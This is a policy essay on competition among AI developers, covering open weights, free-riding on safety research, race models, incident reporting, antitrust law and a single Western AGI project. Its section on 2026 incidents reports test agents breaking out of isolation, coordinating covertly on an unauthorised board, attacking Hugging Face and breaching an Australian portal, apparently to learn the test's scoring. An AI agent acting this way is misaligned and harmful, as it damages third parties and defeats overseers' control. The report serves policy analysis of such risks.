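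Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that prevent people from using AI to develop biological weapons. This concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction about safeguards and doesn't tell us how much help such a model would give. To measure that, researchers would need controlled trials in which people do harmless laboratory work with and without AI, repeated as models improve. Results from beginners would still not show what a trained biologist or a government could do with the same model.

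Releasing a model is still risky when its danger is uncertain, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies if a later trial finds that the model is dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning suggests more caution in biology than in software, because a remedy might take years or not exist.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom calls a world "vulnerable" if some technology makes devastation so easy that it will almost certainly occur unless society changes how it prevents destructive acts. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applies the idea to AGI. She worries that very many people may be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Large organisations lead AI research, but smaller teams follow closely with far fewer resources, and knowledge spreads quickly because researchers tend to publish their work. She thinks a catastrophe is much more likely if more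 than a small number of well-resourced groups can create AGI.

The argument that more holders of a dangerous capability means more risk is strongest when there are thousands or millions of them. Suppose each holder independently has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using the capability to cause a catastrophe. The yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is 0.001 per cent with ten holders, about 10 per cent with 100,000, and 63 per cent with a million. A single developer that published its weights could create a million holders, while ten developers that guarded theirs would create far fewer. Reducing the number of developers therefore helps mainly by making it less likely that one of them publishes the capability or fails to keep it secure.

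People who favour wide access reply that it strengthens defence, because attackers may get the capability anyway and defenders outside a few chosen companies then need it too. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release of GLM-5.3, accept that its abilities can also help defenders. This argument works well for software that people can patch, but it is weaker if attack has a lasting advantage. Bergal considers a case in which the first AGI is safe but can't protect the world from unsafe systems that others build soon afterwards.

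Wide access may also prevent one group from gaining too much power. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list as one catastrophic risk that a group might use a perfectly obedient AGI to dominate the world. They doubt that AGI would give its owner the decisive advantage over everyone else that this would require.

Several developers could check one another's power without publishing their weights, as long as none was too far ahead. Open weights would also let customers, universities and smaller countries resist a dominant company, but criminals and terrorists would get the models too. Open weights would do little to check a leading developer whose own AI was rapidly speeding up its research, because the public would have models from months earlier and much less computing power to run them.

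## Sharing safety findings and warnings

When one developer discovers that a common safeguard can fail, every other developer using that safeguard would be safer if it knew. Yet developers share fewer of these findings than would be best for all of them. Rivals benefit without paying for the research, a disclosure can embarrass the company or expose it to lawsuits, and some safety findings also help rivals build stronger models.

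### Why developers keep safety findings to themselves

Suppose a new safety test costs 10 to develop and would save each of five developers 4 in avoided accidents. Together they would gain 20, but no developer would pay 10 to save itself 4. Each would rather free-ride by using a test that another developer paid for. A single company running all five projects would pay for the test, because it would receive the whole benefit.

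Customers may not reward a developer for safety either. Askell and colleagues point out that people can't judge the safety of a complex AI system themselves, just as airline passengers can't judge the software that flies the plane. Safety also benefits people who never buy the product, as when better brakes protect pedestrians. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit, which they call a kind of worst case, since many employees care about how their work affects society. This concern may help explain why AI companies publish as much safety research as they do.

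Free-riding gets worse as developers are added, because each one receives a smaller share of the benefit from its own discoveries. Adding developers has a mixed effect on the fear of embarrassment. Customers alarmed by an accident have more competitors to switch to, but a company that reports the accident anonymously is also harder to identify. If there are only two developers, the other one will know who wrote the report.

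Having more developers also has a mixed effect on sharing safety findings that raise capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product too, so telling nine rivals strengthens more competitors than telling one. But keeping the method secret gives a developer less of an advantage in a crowded field, because someone else will soon rediscover it.

Free-riding matters less for warnings than for safety findings, because a company that learns of a problem through an accident has no research costs to recover. Telling others what to check may take only a paragraph. Embarrassment and legal risk are the main reasons to keep quiet.

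### Free-riding on computer security

Economists studied this problem in computer security long before AI developers faced it. Around 2000, the American government encouraged companies to form groups that would exchange reports of attacks and ways to stop them. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled a group of two firms. Each chooses its security spending, *x*, to minimise its total expected cost:

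P(x, y) × L + x

Here *L* is the loss from a breach and *P* is the probability of one. *P* falls with the firm's own spending and with *y*, the part of its partner's spending that it benefits from through sharing.

In the simplest case, information from a partner is a perfect substitute for a firm's own security spending. Suppose two firms would each spend 10 without sharing, and then both start sharing half of what they learn. Each now spends 6.7 and gets the equivalent of 3.3 from its partner, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

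Sharing can also raise or lower security. Gordon and colleagues generally assume that a partner's information never makes a firm's own spending more effective, so sharing never leads a firm to spend more. With one of their formulas and a loss of 100, a partner's help cuts the probability of a breach from 10 to 7.1 per cent, even though the firm reduces its spending from 9 to 6.1. With another, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and the probability of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent.

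The firm gains in both examples because its savings outweigh any extra risk. But the calculation leaves out harm to people outside the group. If AI developers used shared findings to spend less on safety, the public could face a higher risk without getting any of the savings.

These results assume that someone makes the firms share. If each firm decides for itself, neither shares anything. When a firm shares, its partner spends less on security and so has less to share in return. The firm's own costs therefore rise. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the proof and the text both give this direction.)

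The table extends the simplest case to larger groups, assuming that the firms' discoveries don't overlap. A firm on its own would spend 10.

| Firms | Spending by each if all share half | Spending by one firm that shares nothing | Spending by each of the others in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A firm that keeps quiet cuts its spending by 25 per cent in a group of two and by 45 per cent in a group of ten. In the larger group, its silence hardly hurts the others, so they have less reason to find out who is keeping quiet and respond.

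Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the losses its partner suffers and giving it a fixed payment in return. Each firm would then want to minimize the two firms' combined costs. But the group would have to verify every loss, and no AI developer could pay for a global catastrophe.

The evidence from real groups was limited but discouraging. In a 2002 survey, about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it notified one of the new information-sharing centres.

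### Close competitors and numerous competitors

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) found that companies may share more security information when they compete more closely. In the paper's model, two firms first choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set their prices.

When one firm shares information with another, customers become more confident in the other firm's product because they know it is learning from its partner. The firm that shares also risks having its information passed on. In January 2003, for example, a software security company cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting vulnerabilities, after accusing it of passing the company's reports to third parties.

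A firm may still gain by sharing. If sharing makes a rival's customers more confident, the rival can charge more, which lets the firm charge more too. Firms share more when their products are more alike, because a price war would do more damage and sharing helps them avoid one. This holds as long as neither firm's security spending takes too many customers from the other.

However, Gal-Or and Ghose's result is about how similar the firms' products are, and their model always has two firms. They also find that larger firms share more, because better security is worth more to a firm with more sales. In a footnote, they add that the incentive to share grows as the number of firms falls. Sharing should therefore be most common among a few large firms with similar products, which fairly describes the leading AI developers at the end of 2026.

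The prediction depends on how the shared information affects the rival. If it makes customers less confident in the rival, neither firm shares anything. If it lowers the rival's cost per sale, as a method that made safeguards cheaper to run would, the rival can cut its prices, which weakens the incentive to share.

Higher prices may also do little to reassure a developer racing to AGI, because a rival that earns more can buy more computing power. Gal-Or and Ghose's model doesn't include a race, so their result applies more to ordinary security problems than to methods that could determine who gets to AGI first.

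In the main version of the model, when one firm shares more, the other does too, and a firm that commits first shares more than it would if both chose at the same time. But two firms acting separately share less than would maximise their joint profits, and even the amount that maximises joint profits is less than would be best for the firms and their customers together. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want governments to encourage firms to coordinate on security, provided that they don't also coordinate on prices.

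### When better safety research speeds up the race

Even if developers shared everything they knew about safety, they might respond by taking more risks and lose some of the benefit. In the first section's example, a safety method led two careful developers to hurry, which doubled the danger from 10 to 20 per cent.

Gan finds a milder version of this effect among three labs that are already racing. He varies how much safety knowledge a month of safety research adds. He doesn't model pooling findings, but it would have a similar effect to increasing that amount. The table gives his results, along with the takeoff's length and the final safety knowledge, both calculated from his formulas.

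| Productivity of safety research | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Safety knowledge at the end | Risk if labs kept their old speed | Actual risk | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (baseline) | 50% | 18 months | 100 | 75% | 75% | – |
| 125 | 61% | 16.9 months | 117 | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 150 | 78% | 15.6 months | 130 | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| 200 | 95% | 14.6 months | 162 | 32% | 44% | 29% |

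The labs speed up because delay has become slightly less useful. Each of the three labs accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 8.3 per cent. When safety research is more productive, each month of it removes a larger fraction of the hazard ahead, but there is less hazard left to remove. At the old speed, the second effect is slightly stronger, so another month's delay reduces the total hazard by a little less than 8.3 per cent. The labs therefore go faster until the reduction is 8.3 per cent again.

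Risk still falls because the labs don't speed up enough to cancel the improvement. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the labs finish about a month earlier and lose that month's research, but they learn 25 per cent more in each remaining month and end up with 17 per cent more safety knowledge.

The number of labs affects how much of the gain from better safety methods they can lose by going faster. Four or five racing labs are already at the 95 per cent limit on capability research, so they couldn't speed up and would probably keep the whole gain, although races with that many labs are more dangerous to begin with. The same limit applies in the last row of the table, where three labs would otherwise have lost more of the gain.

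Making safety research more productive can also slow a race if productivity starts low enough. At three-quarters of the baseline productivity, a month's delay at any speed removes less than the 8.3 per cent of hazard that would make it worthwhile, so three labs race at the 95 per cent limit and the risk is 89 per cent. At the baseline, delay is worthwhile and the labs cut their research share to 50 per cent.

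A single rule setting the pace for all three labs wouldn't remove the response entirely. A 25 per cent improvement in safety research would still raise the best research share from 0.06 to 0.22 per cent, and the risk would fall from 5.8 to 4.9 per cent.

The labs in Gan's model adjust their speed gradually, whereas the developers in the first section's example can only be careful or hurry. Sharing a safety method is therefore most likely to backfire when developers are holding back mainly for fear of an accident and the method removes that fear without removing the danger. It is less likely to backfire if they are racing anyway, because they have less caution to lose.

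### How nuclear operators share their mistakes

American nuclear operators have exchanged safety information since a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in 1979. An industry committee recommended a permanent institute to deal with operating problems at plants, according to the National Academies. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. The President's Commission on the accident called for a systematic review of experience at every plant and a network to pass the lessons quickly to anyone affected.

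INPO's inspection teams include employees of other power plants. Scientific American's *Safety First* explains that these employees can notice flaws that a plant's own staff have overlooked, and can also spread good practice between plants. INPO puts pressure on senior managers too. In a closed session at an annual conference, it shows the chief executives a ranking of their companies from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

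*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the main study of the institute, takes its title from the operators' sense that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. *Nuclear power a leader in safety* (World Nuclear News) quotes official findings that emergency shutdowns had become much rarer and that the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level.

The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill reported those findings and credited INPO with part of the improvement. The findings can't establish how large that part was, because the government also tightened regulation after Three Mile Island and there was no comparable group of plants without such an institute.

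The operators had less to lose by helping each other than AI developers do. Most American utilities in 1979 sold electricity in their own territory at regulated prices, so an operator that helped another plant wasn't helping it to take customers, and the other plant's poor safety record could only hurt the operator. An AI developer may also suffer from a rival's accident, but it may gain the rival's customers, and it could use a safety ranking in its advertising.

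The commission wanted oil companies to copy INPO. *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of its report, argues that government oversight can't reduce drilling risks enough unless the industry also changes its safety culture. But nuclear power had only 26 operating companies at 66 sites, according to World Nuclear News, while the oil industry had many more companies and projects and more varied equipment. Oil companies also worried about revealing their techniques. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* adds that joint action raises antitrust concerns, which are less of a problem for regulated utilities.

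The AI industry resembles nuclear power in having few companies, and the oil industry in that those companies have secrets to protect. There are fewer leading AI developers than there were nuclear operators, so their chief executives could easily meet in one room and would notice who was absent. Adding developers would make it more likely that one performed badly enough to damage the rest. Developers would then have more reason to monitor one another, but they would also have more companies to monitor.

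### Exchange and reporting among AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the closest thing AI developers have to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities in AI systems, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

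A small group like this can share details that would be dangerous to publish, and each member can tell whether it is getting information in return. But the Forum announced no deadline for sharing or penalty for withholding information, so the agreement does little to solve the problem that Gordon and colleagues describe. The Chinese companies that release the most capable open-weight models were also not members when the Forum announced the agreement.

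The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for regular meetings to set safety standards and best practices. It also commits each company to independent audits. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary and doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results, so a rival might never learn of a fault that an auditor found.

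Some laws require developers to report safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority.

The Californian definition is narrow. It covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone may therefore not count.

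The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Neither law requires a developer to warn its rivals. From 2027, California's emergency services office will publish an annual summary of the reports it receives, with the companies' names removed. Anonymity should encourage companies to report frankly, but a rival that needs a warning the same day could wait a year for it.

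### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 show how slowly a warning can travel even when a developer eventually makes it public. OpenAI's agents caused both.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent gets into files on an Australian government portal |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
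| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| August | OpenAI discovers the June breach while reviewing its systems |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports on the July attack |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government about the June breach |

The model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI's technical report says the company traced the attack to its own agents four days after that. OpenAI was the developer best placed to warn others about its agents, but for the week after the attack ended, it didn't know they were involved.

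Having more developers can slow this stage. If only one company had such agents, a victim would know which company to contact. With several developers, each has to search its own records before anyone can identify the source, and with open-weight models the source could be almost anyone.

METR investigated the attack independently. It reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

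Rivals could have used the most urgent part of this earlier. On 20 July, 37 days before the detailed reports, OpenAI knew enough to warn every developer that agents under test might reach real computers, and to advise them to check their test environments and search their records for unexpected connections. It could have done this publicly in a few sentences, without teaching anyone how to build or attack anything.

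Other lessons became clear only through the investigation. A developer that knew just about the break-in might have strengthened the barrier around its tests without checking for secret communication between agents. It might also have missed the role of the scoring system, which could lead agents to misbehave in quite different tests. A quick warning followed by a full analysis would have helped rivals more than either alone.

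The warning would have embarrassed OpenAI, and news that its agents could organise such an attack would have given rivals a hint of how capable its unreleased systems were.

### The delayed notice to Australia

The Australian portal holds statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the dates reported by The Straits Times, OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach between ten days and almost six weeks after discovering it, and between ten and 14 weeks after it happened.

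Most of that time passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, so a stricter reporting deadline would have saved at most the last few weeks. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives it little reason to look for one. A duty to monitor agents and keep searchable records of what they do could have led OpenAI to discover the breach sooner.

If OpenAI had noticed the breach when one of its agents entered a system without permission, it would have had between 11 days and almost six weeks to tighten its controls before the July attack on Hugging Face. A warning to rivals would have given them the same time to check theirs. These steps might not have prevented the attack, since the two incidents may have had different causes.

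Notifying a victim is also more urgent than notifying a rival, because the victim may need to fix the security gap, find out what the intruder saw and tell the people affected. OpenAI could have told the Australian government about the intrusion and which files it involved before understanding why its agent had done it. It could have sent rivals a version of the notice without the portal's name, to protect the victim while still letting rivals know what to look for.

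## What competition law lets developers tell one another

If OpenAI had privately warned its rivals about its agents in July, it would have been exchanging information with competitors. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts such exchanges because companies can use them to raise prices, hold back products or divide up customers.

Having few developers makes both exchanging safety findings and colluding easier, because each developer knows whom to tell and who is keeping quiet. Three companies can agree to delay a product and soon notice if one of them cheats, while thirty would struggle to do either. Competition authorities are therefore most suspicious of exchanges among a few large companies, whose safety findings also matter most.

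The number of developers can affect how competition law treats a collaboration between them. Under American guidelines from 2000, the authorities presumed a research collaboration lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. A collaboration between two of five evenly matched developers could have met this condition, but one between two of three could not, and neither could a project that included the whole industry. The authorities withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

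### The American rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, are usually illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Both tests require an agreement, so a developer that slows down entirely by its own choice does not break section 1.

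The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law, but states and private parties can also sue, and a private party can claim three times its losses. A reassuring statement from the two federal agencies therefore doesn't remove a developer's risk of being sued.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 partly protects companies that carry out joint research under a contract, and organisations that develop standards, by guaranteeing that courts judge that work under the rule of reason. If they notify the authorities, they can also limit any damages to the actual loss. The Act covers joint testing and the exchange of research findings, but not agreements that restrict the supply of a product, or exchanges about prices, costs and marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require.

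AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the authorities asked for comments in February 2026 on new guidelines to replace those of 2000, but had not issued any by July. In September the Department of Justice was considering guidance specifically on AI safety. Its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A developer can also ask the department for a business review letter, which sets out how the department would probably respond to a particular plan.

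### The European rules

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It applies to foreign companies with customers in the EU, and fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen forms of AI cooperation under this rule.

Companies can break Article 101(1) just by exchanging information that makes a competitor's plans easier to predict, including those for research and development. The risk is higher if the information is secret, recent and about individual companies, and if the companies involved have a large share of the market. Hua and Belfield put the likely threshold at a combined share of 10 per cent, which the leading AI developers would easily exceed.

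Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It produces real gains, such as better or safer products.
- Consumers get a fair share of those gains.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving them.
- The agreement does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Developers that want to inspect one another would have trouble meeting the third condition, because an independent institute could do the inspections and would have no commercial use for the secrets it learned. The fourth condition is easier to meet if some competitors stay outside the scheme, but a safety scheme gives more protection when every developer joins.

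Hua and Belfield used the European Commission's older guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The Commission replaced these in 2023, but the factors that make an exchange of information risky remain much the same. Under the new version, exchanging information about future product characteristics that matter to consumers can also be illegal without proof of its effects.

### A vulnerability report

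Telling a rival how attackers get past a common safeguard carries the least legal risk of the four exchanges considered here. Such a warning describes a technical fault and need not reveal anything about prices, products or plans. In 2014 the American authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and in 2015 Congress passed an exemption for it. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum exchange this kind of information.

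The 2015 exemption was for cybersecurity, so it may not cover a report that a model deceives its testers. Felstead still thinks that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Hua and Belfield reach a similar conclusion under European law. They consider rewards for reporting faults low-risk, even between competitors, if the report reveals no more about the sender's own systems than necessary.

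Competition law is therefore a weak excuse for a late warning. OpenAI could probably have warned its rivals in July, without breaking the law in either place, that agents under test might reach real computers. Developers that still want to avoid direct contact may be able to use a government channel. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary clearing house for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

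### A joint safety standard

A standard, such as a common test for dangerous capabilities, is somewhat riskier because it can affect which products reach the market. American courts apply the rule of reason to bodies that develop standards. In Europe, a standard usually falls outside Article 101(1) if:

- companies remain free to develop alternatives;
- all affected competitors can take part in setting it;
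- the procedure is open and transparent;
- everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A standard would fail the second condition if only three leading developers could help write it, or if it excluded new companies. The number of developers also affects how much an auditor can safely publish. Suppose each developer reports its computing power to an auditor, which publishes only the total. If there are two developers, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn its rival's exactly, but if there are ten, each learns only the sum of the other nine.

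Using an auditor also does not protect developers if the auditor merely passes secrets between them. In 2008 a European court upheld a decision against a Swiss consultancy for helping chemical companies run a cartel, although the consultancy did not sell the chemicals itself.

### Notice of a planned release date

A developer might tell its rivals that it plans to release a model in June, so that they can point out dangers before then. This is legally riskier than reporting a fault because it concerns the future. A rival hurrying to release in May might decide it can wait, which could be good for safety but would also weaken the competitive pressure that the law is meant to protect.

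The conversation may also become an agreement. If the rivals object and the developer promises to wait, a European authority could treat the agreement as a restriction "by object", one so harmful by nature that the authority need not prove its effects. An exemption is possible in theory but very hard to get. Hua and Belfield doubt that developers could prove the safety benefit well enough, and recommend sending the material to an independent body that applies published criteria.

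In the United States, exchanging release dates is not automatically illegal, but Felstead lists them as sensitive information that could help companies coordinate without an explicit agreement. The 2014 statement on cyber threats doesn't necessarily cover such exchanges. A company would lower its legal risk by announcing the date publicly, but every other developer would then learn how far along it was.

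### An agreement to limit training

A joint limit on training carries the most antitrust risk because it is an agreement between competitors to produce less, or to produce later. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if a court sees such a limit as nothing more than a restriction on output, a safety argument is unlikely to make it lawful. The 1993 Act wouldn't help much, since it excludes agreements that restrict supply.

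The way developers arrange a pause makes a great difference. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and on any similar models. Felstead assesses four versions of it under American law:

| How the pause comes about | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
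| The developers sign a contract to pause | Considerable risk of *per se* illegality |
| Each developer has its own contract with the same auditor, and pauses if anyone's model fails | Risky, but independent and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | Lawful |

Courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason to restrictions that would normally be illegal *per se*. The Supreme Court did so for American college sport, because teams cannot play one another without agreeing on rules. Developers could argue that safe AGI also needs some joint rules, but the comparison is imperfect because each developer can already sell AI without such rules.

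OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and a court might then see the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

This ranking is awkward for safety because a common rule on research is also what slows the labs most in Gan's model. It also explains why AI companies could disagree in September 2026 about whether they needed legal protection. Existing law leaves room for many safety discussions, but probably not for an agreement to slow down. Amodei wanted government mediation or antitrust waivers for some forms of coordination on pace. Three days after his essay appeared, Chris Lehane said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several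 weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would not close that gap. It would protect exchanges about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from AI companies. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a Bloomberg report that Congress had added the measure to an annual defence bill. Felstead would go further and amend the 1993 Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

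### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits its signatories to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

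Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the event but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Each can choose its own auditor and methods, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

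The audits raise few antitrust problems, because each company arranges its own. The meetings are riskier, and Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that they may raise antitrust concerns. A discussion of how to test for cyberattack skills would resemble ordinary standard-setting, but one about how long to test before release could easily become a discussion of release dates. President Trump's signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940, in a case about oil companies, that tacit approval by officials gives no immunity from the Sherman Act.

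The accord did not settle the question of a slowdown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The day after the signing, the FTC also disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but that investigation had begun weeks earlier and concerns how they contain and disclose incidents.

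### Does safety cooperation protect the leaders?

A developer that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model may go on sale. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspects that the companies want rules to keep challengers out, which he calls "moat-digging." The newsletter AI Central makes a similar charge in *Incumbent Advantage*, which argues that the accord's signatories already have the required teams, auditors and committees. If Congress turned the accord into law, smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to pay for them.

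The burden would be heavier for smaller companies because much of the cost is fixed. If the four layers cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. For now, the accord doesn't impose this burden on non-signatories, since it is voluntary even for signatories.

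Sharing a dangerous model with selected partners can also favour them over their competitors. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing exchange information about vulnerabilities and get access to Claude Mythos Preview, which other companies cannot buy. AI Central cites a ProMarket analysis arguing that this arrangement could breach the Sherman Act and that AI companies have a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access.

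People who favour cooperation reply that careful design can limit these dangers. Hua and Belfield propose that an independent body do the audits, offer them to every developer on the same objective terms, and keep commercial secrets from competitors. Mondaq advises companies to define each project narrowly and keep making their own business decisions. A public record of who met, what they discussed and which standards they adopted would help excluded companies challenge an unfair rule, and it could leave out the technical details of a dangerous capability.

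These safeguards are better at preventing collusion than at protecting small developers from high fixed costs. A standard can be honest, open and well documented and still be too expensive for a small developer to meet. Legislators could apply the most expensive requirements only to models above a certain level of capability, though a small company with a very dangerous model would still have to meet them.

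### Mergers

Two developers that merged could share everything without breaking section 1, and Armstrong and colleagues favoured mergers as a way to reduce the number of racing teams. But under their 2023 merger guidelines, American regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of a highly concentrated market by more than 100 points. In the earlier example of five developers, a merger of the third and fourth would raise the index by 300 points.

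The guidelines also warn against a merger that would let a company cut its rivals off from something they need to compete, as *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) notes. This warning could apply to Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which many smaller developers rely on to distribute their models.

A competition authority could most easily consider catastrophic risk where it overlaps with competition. If customers choose between two developers partly for their safety, a merger might weaken the pressure on both to be careful, which would be a reason to block it. The companies might answer that merging would let them work more slowly and test more. They would need evidence, and would have to show that they couldn't achieve the same result without merging, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that has never happened.

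This test mostly doesn't cover danger to people who are not customers. A government would probably need a separate power, such as a national security review or a new law, to approve or block a merger on that ground alone.

In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said that concentration did not seem to be a problem in AI because the United States had at least five frontier developers that kept overtaking one another (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). A merger between two of them would weaken that argument, even if it also made the race safer.

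## The case for and against a single developer

A merger between two leading developers would still leave others at or near the frontier. Some people would go further and combine all AGI development, at least in the West, into one project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs.

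The safety case for a single developer has four premises:

- Without rivals there is no race.
- One organisation is easier to guard than many.
- Inside one organisation, a safety finding reaches every team.
- A developer that nobody can overtake can afford to wait.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would be good or bad. They tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and accept that a much higher estimate could change their answer.

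### Without rivals there is no race

Gan's model supports this premise, because in it a single lab is as cautious as several labs under a common rule. But the model does not include foreign rivals.

If American developers combined their computing power, they might move further ahead of China and have more time to pause later. Forethought gives several reasons why this could fail. China might merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. The American project might become bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the American lead were seven months, merging added five, and China's response took away eight, the lead would shrink to four months.

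The reason for merging also matters, because a government that created a single project to beat China would find it politically harder to stop when the project was ahead. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and two co-authors warn that an American bid for exclusive control could provoke Chinese retaliation, possibly a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American project could start the race that its supporters want to win.

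Competition at home may also be less harmful than the premise assumes. Governments can regulate it, and companies have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. In *Should there be just one western AGI project*, an online discussion of the Forethought note, one commenter doubted that this "race to the top" was happening. The commenter later added that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers had switched to them anyway because they were more capable.

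### One organisation is easier to guard

The same commenter supposes that a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single project. If there are three projects and the thief has to divide the effort among them, each attack might have a one-in-three chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 70 per cent. For the three projects together to be as secure as the single one, each would have to reduce the thief's chance to about 21 per cent.

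A single project would be a more valuable target, and other governments would learn from its creation how much the United States valued AGI. Forethought expects that the weights would be harder to steal, but that attempts would be more serious and might come earlier, before the defences are ready. A single project might therefore keep its weights from criminals and smaller states but not from China, which has the most skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

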